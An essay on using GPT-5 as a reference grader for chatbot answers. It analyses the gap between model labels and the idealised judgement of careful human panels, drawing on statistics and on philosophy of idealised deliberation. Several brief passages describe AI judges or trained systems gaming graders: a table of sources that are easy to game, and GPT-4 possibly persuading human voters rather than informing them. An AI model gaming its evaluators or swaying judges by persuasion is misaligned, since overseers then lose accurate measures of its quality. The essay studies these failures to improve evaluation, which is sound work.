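# Frontier models as oracles for quality: GPT-5 and the gap to idealised deliberation

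## What a model oracle is and what it stands in for

A model oracle is a large language model whose verdicts an evaluation treats as correct. Developers seldom have an answer key for judging a chatbot's answers, and people who could grade them carefully are slow and expensive. Many developers therefore have a capable, expensive model grade a sample, and use its grades as the standard for everything else, including the cheaper models that grade most of the answers. Evaluators have used OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, in this way. Its verdict stands in for the one that well-informed people would reach if they had all the time they needed, and the gap between the two is harder to measure than it may seem.

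### One answer, three verdicts

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice a landlord must give before entering the flat. The chatbot replies in six courteous paragraphs, says the notice period is 24 hours and cites a section of the local housing code. The chatbot is the system under test, the model, prompt or agent whose outputs someone wants to evaluate.

A small, inexpensive model, the cheap judge, reads the question and the reply and returns a score, S, of 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5, the oracle, reads the same text and returns a label, Y, of 0.75, taking off marks for padding. A group of housing lawyers and tenants with unlimited time and a law library would look up the section, find that the legislature replaced it two years ago and that the notice period is now 48 hours, and settle on 0.40. This is the idealised judgement, Y*, the verdict that a stated group of judges would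 reach with unlimited time, information and care. Nobody ever observes Y*, so we can give it a value here only because the example is made up.

Evaluators use the term "ground truth" for whatever they count as right when they score something else. It is sometimes easy to establish. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of a program meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is wrong if it does not return 5 for 15 and 20. The tenant's question has no such test, and Huyen points out that open-ended tasks allow too many good answers for anyone to list them all for comparison. An evaluator who calls Y the ground truth for a question like the tenant's is deciding how to run the evaluation, and that decision is not evidence of how good GPT-5 is at housing law.

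A judge also needs a rubric, the written criteria for a good answer. One study with GPT-5 as the oracle gave it and the cheap judge the same one-sentence rubric, which called for a score from 0 to 100 based on relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness. The rubric omits accuracy, although helpfulness arguably includes it. A judge who applied the four criteria literally could give the tenant's reply a high score. Some of the distance between Y and Y* can therefore come from the rubric, and a better model would not remove that part.

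The format of the verdict also matters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes scoring a single answer from pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers to one question and picks the better or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference solution for the judge to consult. The number of pairs grows quickly as systems are added, from 10 for five systems to 190 for twenty. Scoring avoids this growth, but scores can miss fine differences between two answers and are likely to shift more when the evaluator changes the judge model. When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's single scores into preferences, these matched its direct comparisons 97% of the time among clear verdicts, but only 70% of the time when ties and inconsistent votes were included. Changing the format therefore seldom reversed a verdict,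 but it often affected whether there was a clear one. The symbols S, Y and Y* work for both formats. In a comparison, Y is 1 if the first answer wins, 0 if it loses and ½ for a tie.

### Splitting the error

What the evaluator cares about is how far the cheap score lies from the idealised judgement. Adding and subtracting Y splits that distance in two:

S − Y* = (S − Y) + (Y − Y*)

The cheap judge scores the tenant's reply 0.50 too high (0.90 instead of 0.40). GPT-5 also scores it too high, by 0.35, and the remaining 0.15 is the difference between the cheap judge's score and GPT-5's.

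An evaluator can estimate the average of S − Y by having the oracle label a random sample of the answers the cheap judge has already scored, then averaging the differences. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels estimate the average to within about 0.04 at 95% confidence, and 400 labels to within about 0.02. At OpenAI's November 2025 prices, 250 GPT-5 labels on ordinary chat answers cost about 55 cents, roughly sixteen times what a small judge model cost for the same work.

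The other term, Y − Y*, is the oracle error, and more labels from the same oracle do not help us estimate or reduce it. Suppose that in one world GPT-5's labels equal the idealised judgement everywhere, while in another they run 0.35 too high on every answer that cites outdated law. The cheap judge and GPT-5 behave identically in both worlds, so any table of S and Y values is equally likely in either. A million labels would give a very precise estimate of GPT-5's average verdict but would not help us tell which world we are in.

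Only a source of judgement closer to Y* can provide information about the oracle error. Suppose the evaluator pays a housing lawyer to spend an afternoon on the tenant's reply, and call the lawyer's verdict H. The error can again be split in two, as Y − Y* = (Y − H) + (H − Y*). The evaluator can now measure Y − H, the difference between GPT-5 and the lawyer. The remainder, H − Y*, is the difference between one lawyer's afternoon of work and unlimited deliberation by the whole group. It may be much smaller than the original error, but switching to better sources won't reduce it to zero, because each has its own unmeasured gap from Y*.

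The two terms in the original identity can also have opposite signs, so correcting a cheap score to match the oracle can move it away from Y*. For example, a curt but correct reply might have an S of 0.70, a Y of 0.50 and a Y* of 0.70. The cheap judge is exactly right, but an evaluator who corrects the cheap scores to match the oracle would lower this one to 0.50 and regard the change as an improvement. Correcting toward the oracle removes the first term on average, but whether it brings the scores nearer to Y* depends on the second term, which nobody has measured.

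Oracle error has a further division inside it. Ask GPT-5 to grade the same reply several times and write the label from call j as

Y_j = Y* + b + e_j

Here e_j is noise, which varies from one call to the next and averages zero, and b is bias, the systematic error. Averaging k independent calls divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k but does not change b. If GPT-5 has no access to the current housing code, it will still miss the change in the law on its hundredth reading of the tenant's reply.

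Anyone can detect noise by running the judge twice, and Huyen lists inconsistent scores among the reasons teams hesitate to use AI judges. But a more consistent judge is not necessarily more accurate. Zheng and colleagues raised GPT-4's consistency under a change of answer order from 65.0% to 77.5% by putting three worked examples in the prompt, at four times the cost per call, but warned that accuracy might not have improved. Randomisation can make some biases behave like noise. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, for example, randomising the order makes the bias affect both systems equally. Similar randomisation can't correct errors caused by a fact the judge doesn't know.

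### The bridge assumption

An evaluation that reports results in terms of Y and draws conclusions about Y* needs something to connect them. With X for the prompt and A for the answer, the connection is the bridge assumption:

E[Y* | X, A] = E[Y | X, A]

E is an average, and the bar means "given". So the assumption is that, for each prompt and answer, the oracle's label equals the idealised judgement on average. Both the label and the judgement can be noisy, but the label can't be biased for any prompt or answer.

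The researchers who stated the assumption in this form use GPT-5 labels to correct cheap scores, and they list the assumption apart from those their method can test. They call the choice of oracle a governance question outside their statistical framework, one that needs domain expertise and separate checks that the oracle measures what it should. This is fair, because no estimator built from S and Y could make those checks. But their report that the method ordered pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time at its best refers only to agreement with the order that GPT-5's own labels produce.

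Their verbal gloss on the assumption is looser than the equation. It asks only that Y be close enough to Y* for improvement on one to be approximately improvement on the other. The looser version is the more believable one, and it is worth working out how much an evaluator really needs. Write b(X, A) for the oracle's bias on a given prompt and answer. The bridge assumption sets b to zero everywhere. To estimate one system's average quality, it is enough that b averages zero over that system's answers, so that leniency on some questions offsets harshness on others. To compare two systems, even that is more than necessary:

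E₁[Y] − E₂[Y] = (E₁[Y*] − E₂[Y*]) + (E₁[b] − E₂[b])

The subscripts show whose answers the average covers. If GPT-5 scores everyone's answers a tenth of a point too high, the last bracket is zero and the comparison is sound, although both absolute scores are wrong.

The bias distorts a comparison when it is correlated with something that differs between the systems. Suppose one chatbot cites outdated law in a fifth of its answers and GPT-5 overrates each of those by 0.35, while a rival tells users to check the current code and is not overrated. The first chatbot then gains an unearned 0.07 in its average score, which is enough to reverse a close ranking. Whether GPT-5 was a sound choice for a given study therefore usually depends on whether the systems differ in some way that raises GPT-5's ratings but would not raise those of careful people.

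### From human labels to model oracles

Using a model as the reference is recent. Huyen recounts that human experts were the final judges for most of the history of machine learning. A fraud detector, for example, was good if it matched the judgments of professional fraud analysts, who labelled a set of transactions in advance so that the same labels could be used to test each new model. Chatbots made this harder because their answers are open-ended and every new version produces new answers to grade.

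A model judge got a systematic test in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 judged the answers too. Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation the gold standard and GPT-4 a surrogate for it, so they used the human votes as the reference for testing GPT-4.

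Among votes that were not ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen human 85% of the time, while two randomly chosen humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Later writers often cite the first pair of numbers as evidence that GPT-4 judges as well as people do, and the numbers roughly support that for this kind of question. They do not show that GPT-4 was more accurate than people, because a judge that reliably sides with the majority will agree with individual voters more often than they agree with one another, whether or not the majority is right. Agreement also depended on how easy the comparison was, ranging from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs.

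When a voter in the same study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. Voters found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. So a good share of these "gold" votes were first impressions that one counterargument could overturn. Perhaps GPT-4 had noticed things the voters had missed, or perhaps it was just persuasive; the study had no better judge to determine which. Either way, a quick human vote falls somewhat short of the idealised judgement, Y*.

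Zheng and colleagues also recorded the first well-known faults of model judges. When GPT-4 compared two very similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. When the researchers padded answers by repeating a list in different words, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 8.7% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 did so in 91.3%. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, though the researchers thought they had too little data to establish that it favoured its own work. It sometimes marked a wrong solution to a mathematics problem as correct, even though it could solve the problem when asked separately.

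MT-Bench used people's judgments as the reference. Within about two years, some evaluators had replaced them with those of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, and were measuring small models against GPT-5's labels. Huyen gives the main argument for such a change, which is that experts are often unavailable and AI now outperforms them on some tasks, so their verdicts no longer set the standard. This is a good argument against relying on experts for those tasks, but a weaker one for relying on any particular model, because experts who cannot judge the answers cannot easily check the model that judges them either.

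### GPT-5 among the models of December 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025) presented it as the company's smartest model so far. OpenAI now limits that description to the time of the launch, and its GPT-5 page directs readers to GPT-6, its latest model. An evaluator who still uses the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as the oracle may therefore be using it to grade more capable systems, which Huyen compares to a student marking the teacher's solution.

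Even at launch, GPT-5 did not lead on every test. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 with high reasoning scored 9.9% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, while its competitor Grok 4 Thinking scored 16%. The two were almost level on the companion test ARC-AGI-1, where GPT-5 scored 65.7% and Grok 4 Thinking 66.7%.

Solving puzzles is a different skill from grading answers, though. In 2023, GPT-4 made mistakes when grading answers to problems it could solve. A newer model may well catch errors that GPT-5 misses, but we cannot infer from puzzle scores how much smaller its oracle error would be on open-ended questions like the tenant's.

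## Defining the judgement that unlimited deliberation would reach

An evaluator who has not defined Y* cannot estimate the error of GPT-5 or any successor. Granting a stated group unlimited time, information and care still leaves most of the choices in that definition open. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) lists user satisfaction, expert judgement and business metrics as examples of outcomes that evaluations try to capture but that are costly to measure. The tenant's six courteous paragraphs might do well on user satisfaction and badly on expert judgement. The paper's method estimates the average oracle label, whichever outcome the label is meant to track, so someone has to choose the outcome first.

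Philosophers have worked on a similar problem for decades, mostly to explain what makes an act right or a life good. Some of their accounts idealise the judge, while others idealise the judge's opinions or the process of thinking.

### Ideal observers, considered judgements and full information

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) analyses "this act is right" as a claim about how any ideal observer would react to the act. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact, can vividly imagine every event from every side, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. An observer judging the tenant's reply would know the current housing code and could picture the evening when the landlord turns up at the door. But the analysis works only if all such observers would react alike, and the listed traits do not ensure this, because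 two otherwise normal people can differ in how much padding they forgive in a reply.

In theories of this kind, as the philosopher Kawall explains, acts are right because an ideal observer would favour them; the observer does not detect a rightness that was already there. Ideal observer accounts of aesthetic properties are also common. An evaluator needs to know whether the answer to a question depends on an ideal observer's reaction. The notice period is 48 hours whatever a panel thinks, so a panel that settles on 24 is wrong, and we can test a way of deliberating on legal questions with known answers. We can't run that test on whether a eulogy is moving. If an ideal judge's reaction is what makes the eulogy good, the evaluator must choose the procedure without known answers to check it against.

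In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls started from people's considered judgements, the opinions that remain after we set aside those we formed hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or with something to gain. We then compare these judgements with general principles and revise whichever side seems weaker until the two fit, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. For example, a grader might believe that a more complete answer is always better but give the padded reply a low mark, and would then have to give up either the principle or the mark. Rawls left open whether such an equilibrium exists and whether it is unique, and suggested that the starting judgements or the course of reflection might affect where it ends.

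Full-information accounts idealise what a person knows. In two papers of 1986, *Facts and Values* and *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton tied a person's good to what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want the actual person to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk without realising he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. The informed Lonnie considers what is good for someone who knows less than he does, and a judge of chatbot answers should do the same. A panel that knows the housing code by heart doesn't need it explained, and would mark every explanation down if it graded answers by their use to itself. It should ask what would help this tenant, who knows only what tenants usually know.

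Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a similar account but also relies on convergence. It holds that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, which includes having true beliefs and a coherent set of desires. Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances, and accepted that without convergence there would be no reasons of this kind. An evaluator does not need convergence on every question, because a quality score is still useful if it covers only the questions on which people would converge.

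### Extrapolated volition and simulated reflection

Writers on artificial intelligence took up the idea to give a machine a goal without listing human values one by one. *Indirect normativity*, an online reference entry, uses that term for specifying an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good its author would judge that world to be after idealised reflection. Replacing "world" with "answer" gives something very close to Y*.

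In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were closer to who they wish to be. The full definition adds that people would have "grown up farther together", and that the AI should act where their wishes agree. Knowing more would correct the choice of Fred, a hypothetical person who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond that is really in box B. Thinking faster would help someone who would otherwise need another week on a problem to see a simpler plan. Being closer to who he wishes to be would rule out Fred's wish to kill Steve, which he would repudiate if he were free of the hatred behind it. The definition includes growing up together because people who reflect alone in a padded cell may reach quite different conclusions from people who talk to each other.

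Yudkowsky also proposed three measures, which he called ad hoc, of how far to trust an extrapolation. All three also apply to a panel of judges. Spread is high when the outcome is unpredictable or random. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone won't want a banana if he gets one but will complain if he doesn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and it ranges from wishes they would readily agree with once they heard the explanation to wishes they would find incomprehensible.

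The order of steps in the definition is open to challenge. The online post *CEV* argues that coherence gets harder the more we extrapolate, so it would be better to find people's shared volition first and extrapolate that. Evaluators face the same choice when they decide whether judges should deliberate alone and then pool their verdicts, or first agree on common standards and deliberate from those.

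Christiano (2012) tried to make the idea mathematically precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He did not think the result was an adequate solution to controlling AI, and claimed only that it was the first precise goal he knew of that was "not terrible". A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, summarises the proposal as building a mathematical model of a single human brain, placing it in a simulated environment to reflect on the good for centuries, and adopting whatever utility function it comes up with. The post compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to state and very hard to compute. It objects that the answer may depend on whose brain we model, at what age we start, what environment we simulate and how long we run it. Even hunger raises a problem, since hungry people reason badly, but having been hungry is part of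 why people sympathise with others.

Long reflection might also damage the person doing it. In the discussion *formalizing value extrapolation*, a reader imagined spending a lifetime in a box with one moral question, becoming resentful or mentally ill after ten years, and giving the wrong answer out of spite. The proposal's author replied that the person would have unlimited computing power and could begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. The author conceded that values might still change, for example because people who discover they are hypothetical may come to care more about hypothetical people. The reader then objected that early choices about the surroundings could affect all later ones, which would make the outcome chaotic.

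In a later proposal, *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), a person called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates Hugh, who has access to the same machine, and so on without end. If asked to score the tenant's reply, Hugh could ask the machine whether the legislature has amended the cited section, and the copy answering that question could ask narrower ones. Each copy might work for an afternoon, so the process gains depth without exhausting anyone or requiring centuries of solitary thought.

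A commenter on the post observes that the definition picks out a fixed point, an answer that stays the same when we run the process on it, and that there are probably many, some of them weird. Suppose every Hugh forwards the question unchanged and repeats the reply he gets. Then a score of 0.4 satisfies the definition, and so does 0.9. We can avoid this by starting with an unaided Hugh, then taking a Hugh who consults him, and so on. This gives a definite sequence of verdicts, but the sequence may never settle on one.

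### The verdict as a limit

Let J(t) be the verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the chosen judges hold after deliberating for a time t. The idealised judgement is then

Y* = lim J(t) as t → ∞

This limit exists only if, for every tolerance, however small, the verdict eventually stays within that tolerance of Y*. Since the scale has a floor and a ceiling, J(t) can fail to converge only by moving back and forth forever. The gap between the highest and lowest levels it keeps returning to then measures how unsettled the question is.

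There is one case in which mathematics guarantees a limit. Suppose the judge is estimating a fixed quantity Q, such as whether the stated notice period is correct, forgets nothing, and updates by the rules of probability. Then

J(t) = E[Q | everything learned by time t]

and Doob's martingale convergence theorem implies that J(t) converges with probability one. The order of the evidence makes no difference to the result either, because the final estimate depends only on the whole body of evidence. Two judges who start with different prior beliefs can still end apart if the evidence doesn't settle Q, but for a question of housing law it usually will.

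The assumption that Q is fixed often fails for questions of taste and value, because deliberation changes what the judge is looking for. In the banana example, the judgement never converges, because each verdict creates the grounds for reversing it.

A verdict can also converge without being unique, as in Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability. Suppose a judge begins with one point in an answer's favour and one against. Each new consideration is ambiguous, and the chance that she reads it as favourable equals the share of favourable points so far. That share is certain to converge, but its limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After a thousand considerations, one more moves her verdict by at most a thousandth, and she will sincerely report a firm opinion. If she started again, she would probably reach another firm opinion, perhaps a very different one.

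An evaluator needs several independent deliberations from the same starting point to establish that Y* is unique. Seeing one deliberation, or one model's reasoning, reach a stable judgement isn't enough.

### The same evidence in two orders

Suppose a user writes that her father has weeks to live and keeps asking how her brother's business is doing. It went bankrupt last month. One chatbot suggests gently telling him the truth, while another suggests reassuring him that her brother will be all right without mentioning the bankruptcy.

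A judge has two files of testimony. The candour file comes from families who regretted hiding bad news, and the kindness file comes from families who were glad they hid it. She gives candour a weight between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5, and prefers the candid reply whenever the weight is above 0.5. When she reads a file, she moves the weight half of the remaining distance towards 1 for candour or 0 for kindness. If the file opposes the way she already leans, she moves it only a tenth of the distance.

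If she reads the candour file first, her weight rises to 0.75, and the kindness file then lowers it only to 0.675. If she reads the kindness file first, her weight falls to 0.25, and the candour file then raises it only to 0.325. She reaches opposite verdicts from the same pages, and rereading makes the difference larger. As she keeps alternating between the files, her weight ends up moving between 0.82 and 0.91 if she started with candour, and between 0.09 and 0.18 if she started with kindness. Her preference between the replies therefore has a limit in each order, but the two limits are opposite.

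Other ways of updating give other results from the same two files:

| How she updates on each reading | Candour file first | Kindness file first |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance, or a tenth if the file opposes her leaning | Candid reply wins for good | Reassuring reply wins for good |
| Half the distance every time | Weight swings between 0.67 and 0.33, no limit | Weight swings between 0.33 and 0.67, no limit |
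| Every reading counts equally | Weight tends to 0.50, a tie | Weight tends to 0.50, a tie |

I think the first rule is biased and a careful judge would use the third for the notice period, where we could check which rule leads to the correct answer more often. The father's question is less clear. Someone who has thought hard about honesty and then gives less weight to the next moving story might be closed-minded, or might just have a settled view. Equal counting also lets whoever assembles the files decide the result by adding more testimony on one side.

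### Three objections to the ideal

David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether anyone could have the knowledge that these accounts require. To compare possible lives fairly, the ideal judge seems to need first-hand experience of each. If she lives them one after another, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones, and she cannot experience what it is like to live in ignorance of the alternatives. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, we cannot be sure that she could remember them all at once without distorting them.

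The best reply is that no single judge needs to have had all the experiences. A panel can include people who have lived through different things and can describe them to one another. Their descriptions will be incomplete, but grading a chatbot's answer requires far less than ranking whole lives does. Sobel's worry still applies to the father's question, because the panel can include families who kept the secret but not the fathers who died reassured, whose experience the judges most need to know about.

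In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati also questioned whether a fully informed person's judgement has authority for the original person. People take in information from a point of view that depends on their character, and absorbing all of it might change that character so much that the informed person is no longer a suitable judge for the original one. A tenant might then have no reason to care what their transformed self would think of an answer.

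A defender can idealise in small steps and require the person to accept each one. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that, in everyday life, a helpful friend shouldn't extrapolate someone's wishes beyond the point where that person would readily agree. The tenant would accept the lawyers' verdict as soon as they showed her the amended section, so she needs little idealisation and the verdict has authority for her. The drawback is that the evaluator has to leave out verdicts that today's users could not come to accept, even if some are correct.

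In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) raises the most troublesome objection for anyone writing a specification, that somebody has to choose the idealising procedure and nothing outside the judge determines the choice. If we use the judge's present attitudes to choose it, those attitudes escape criticism, and they may conflict with one another anyway. If we use her idealised attitudes, the definition is circular. It isn't enough that whoever comes out of a procedure would approve of it, because brainwashing could pass that test too. There is also a regress. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would be a good authority, why not a hundred copies, or a billion years?

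Carlsmith imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. Someone who now values altruism learns that reading it would convert her too. The novel may be brainwashing, or it may offer a better view of life, and she would believe the latter after reading it. A mild version of this problem arose in the MT-Bench study, where some voters were willing to change their votes after reading GPT-4's reasoning, and nobody could tell whether it had given them insight or only persuaded them. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* allows more time to consider arguments only if they aren't "hacking my brain", but someone still has to decide which arguments do that.

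There are two partial replies. The first is that the regress does no harm where J(t) converges, because past some point more copies and centuries don't change the judgement. Carlsmith considers this reply and notes that we would still have to choose which procedure to take to its limit. The second, also in the essay, is to tolerate some vagueness. Carlsmith's possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would devote their resources to eating bricks. An evaluator can likewise try several reasonable procedures and trust the verdicts on which they all agree. The objection has much less force for factual questions, where there is an independent truth to check a procedure against, but I don't think it has a full answer for questions of value, where the evaluator should state that they are choosing a standard.

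### Writing the ideal down

The specification describes a hypothetical panel that nobody will convene in full, but evaluators can use it to identify real judges who would approximate the panel more closely than GPT-5 does. It also prevents anyone from redefining quality after seeing the labels. The bridge assumption, which equates the oracle's average label with Y*, has no definite meaning until the specification exists.

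The evaluator should therefore write the definition of Y* before the oracle grades anything, and should not define Y* as whatever GPT-5 would conclude on reflection. That definition would make GPT-5 the standard for its own judgements, which is the kind of self-approval Carlsmith warns about. Any error that GPT-5 would still make however long it thought would count as correct.

Here is how it might look for the tenant's question and the question about the father.

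| | Notice period (factual) | Dying father (values) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose deliberation | Housing lawyers who practise in the city, and tenants who rent there | People who have lost a parent, people with a terminal illness, and hospice staff, from each of the main communities the chatbot serves |
| On whose behalf | A tenant with no legal training | This user and her father, given what she says about them |
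| Information | The code in force on the day of the question, its amendments and relevant cases | Testimony from both sides, and research on how dying people take bad news |
| What judges do not see | The name of the system, and any other model's verdict | The same, and any argument that a model wrote for either reply |
| Procedure | Check each legal claim separately, then discuss the answer as a whole | Twenty separate panels, half of which read the candour file first; equal space for both sides |
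| When to stop | No verdict has moved by more than 0.05 in two rounds | No panel has changed its preference in two rounds |
| Aspects of quality | Legal accuracy first, with a ceiling of 0.5 if the period is wrong; then usefulness, clarity and length | Care for both people, honesty about what the chatbot cannot know, practical help and tone |
| What to record | One score, or one for each reading of the law if it is unsettled | The share of panels preferring each reply, with their reasons |

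The choice of group matters more in the second column than in the first. Lawyers from another firm would find the same amendment, but families and cultures differ over what to tell the dying, and a panel from one community could agree unanimously without representing the views of others.

The ceiling on scores for inaccurate answers is a value judgement within a mostly factual task. Without it, panel members could agree on every fact about the tenant's reply and still split between 0.40 and 0.70, depending on how much they think courtesy and clarity can make up for a wrong number. Scoring each aspect separately is often worthwhile because the panel can then agree on the accuracy score even if it still disagrees about the weights.

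The stopping rule replaces the limit with a tolerance. Pólya's urn shows that two rounds with little change do not prove there is only one possible final verdict, so the evaluator uses twenty separate panels to test for others. If the ten panels that read the candour file first mostly prefer the candid reply and the other ten mostly prefer the reassuring one, the order of reading is producing the verdict, and the evaluator should record that Y* depends on order. If the panels split in about the same proportion whichever file came first, their disagreement has some other source.

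### When careful judges still disagree

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls listed what he called the burdens of judgement, the reasons why sincere, competent people may never agree. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, concepts can be unclear in borderline cases, and people weigh the same considerations differently, partly because they have led different lives. More deliberation may reduce some of these differences, but it won't necessarily remove them.

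Suppose twelve of the twenty panels prefer the candid reply, eight prefer the reassuring one, and more discussion changes nothing. Averaging gives 0.60, an accurate but ambiguous summary, because twenty panels that each only slightly preferred the candid reply might also report 0.60. In the first case a large minority of users would think the winning reply was wrong, while in the second almost any user would find either reply acceptable. The evaluator should therefore keep the distribution of verdicts. If the proportions can't be defended, perhaps because nobody can say how many panels each community should have, it is more honest to report only the set of verdicts that survive deliberation.

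Split verdicts also affect comparisons between systems. If an evaluator compares two chatbots on 100 prompts, careful judges might settle 80 of them and stay divided on the other 20. If the first chatbot wins 48 of the 80, its overall win rate is anywhere from 48% to 68%, depending on whose verdict counts for the divided prompts, and further labelling will not narrow that range. If 60% of the panels favour the first chatbot on each divided prompt and every panel counts equally, its win rate is 60%.

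Counting every panel equally is a choice. Yudkowsky rejected simple majorities and suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. That seems reasonable when one reply would merely disappoint most people and the other would deeply hurt a few. But weighting preferences by strength requires a measure that people can't inflate by sounding more certain, and I don't know of a good one. Reporting the range alongside the equally weighted figure at least lets readers apply their own weights.

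Yudkowsky also thought that when spread and muddle are too high, an AI should leave the problem pending or call a programmer rather than guess. An evaluator can similarly allow the label "unsettled", so that a divided question isn't recorded as a confident win. Yudkowsky would require less agreement to rule something out than to pursue a specific goal, and this asymmetry suits quality judgements well. Panels that split twelve to eight over candour might all agree that a third reply, which tells the user to say that business is booming and supplies invented sales figures, is worse than either of the other two.

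## Choosing the best available source of ground truth

Nobody will convene the full hypothetical panel, so the evaluator has to label answers with a source that exists. The available sources can be ranked by how closely they track the idealised judgement. They range from a program that checks mathematical proofs to a small model that scores an answer for about a hundredth of a cent.

The table gives rough ratings for typical cases. A source is valid if it is unbiased on the aspect of quality in question, and independent if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the system under test. It is easy to game if a developer, or a system in training, can get a better verdict without improving the answer.

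| Source | Validity | Noise | Cost | Delay | Independence | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or test suite | Very high for the property it checks, none beyond that | Almost none | Low to run, high to write | Seconds to hours | High, unless solutions leaked into training | Easy where checks are incomplete |
| Realised outcome | High if it is what people care about | High, with many other causes | High | Weeks to years | High | Moderate |
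| Expert panel that deliberates | Highest for most open-ended answers | Moderate | Very high | Weeks | High if blinded | Hard |
| Single expert | High within the specialty | Moderate to high | High | Days | High if blinded | Moderate |
| Crowd votes | Good for taste, poor for facts | High per vote, low on average | Moderate | Hours to days | High | Easy, through length and polish |
| Frontier model with tools and long reasoning | Good where it can look things up | Low to moderate | Many times one call | Minutes | Low if related to the system | Moderate |
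| One call to that model | Fair | Low to moderate | A fraction of a cent | Seconds | Low if related to the system | Fairly easy |
| Cheap judge | Poor to fair | Low to moderate | About a sixteenth of one call | Seconds | Low if related to the system | Easy |

### How the order changes with the question

For the tenant's notice period, the best source of ground truth is a panel of housing lawyers, followed by one lawyer with an afternoon to spend on the question. A frontier model that can open the current housing code probably comes next, because it can find the amended section. The same model in a single call may have learned only the old 24-hour rule. Tenants voting on the reply rank near the bottom, since most would have to guess and the reply's courteous tone would sway some of them.

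The sources of ground truth rank differently for the dying father's question. Tools help the model less because there is no code to inspect. Votes from people who have lost a parent show how it would feel to receive each reply. They may even be a better guide than a single hospice nurse, who can't represent families that disagree with one another.

Realised outcomes can be better than all of these sources when they measure the right thing. Huyen points out that it is easier to see who won a game of chess than to judge the strength of one move. But outcomes have many causes. If a shop changes its recommendation system in the same week that a promotion begins, purchases may rise because of the promotion. Huyen advises separating the two effects with an A/B test, which assigns some users to the old version and others to the new one.

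Outcomes can also arrive too late. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) tracked what happened to 680 papers that a machine learning conference rejected in 2014 and how often other researchers cited them. Someone choosing a chatbot can't wait seven years for results like these, and citation counts partly measure how fashionable a subject is.

An oracle's independence from the system it grades deserves more weight than it usually gets, because shared mistakes look like agreement. If a chatbot and its oracle both learned the repealed section from the same web pages, the oracle will mark the error as correct, and so will a second model trained on those pages. Human experts can also lose their independence if they read a model's verdict before forming their own.

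### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. It comes close to a perfect oracle for whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The best recent example of its limits is a result about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's models proved in Lean that the theory exists as a mathematical object. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, then reviewed the result.

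*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported in early November that the committee was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The committee did not need to recheck the logic. Later that month, Douglas and colleagues wrote that for such a problem a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

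The experts also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. No proof checker could have found this, because crediting earlier work is not part of the theorem. The committee is therefore a better source of ground truth than Lean for judging the whole submission, although Lean is far more reliable than any committee for checking whether a particular step is valid.

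Matching a formal statement to the intended one is harder than it sounds. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the Xena blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and setting a, b and c all to zero gives a solution. This error would come to light because nobody could prove the false statement, but an error that made a theorem easier to prove would go unnoticed because the proof would go through.

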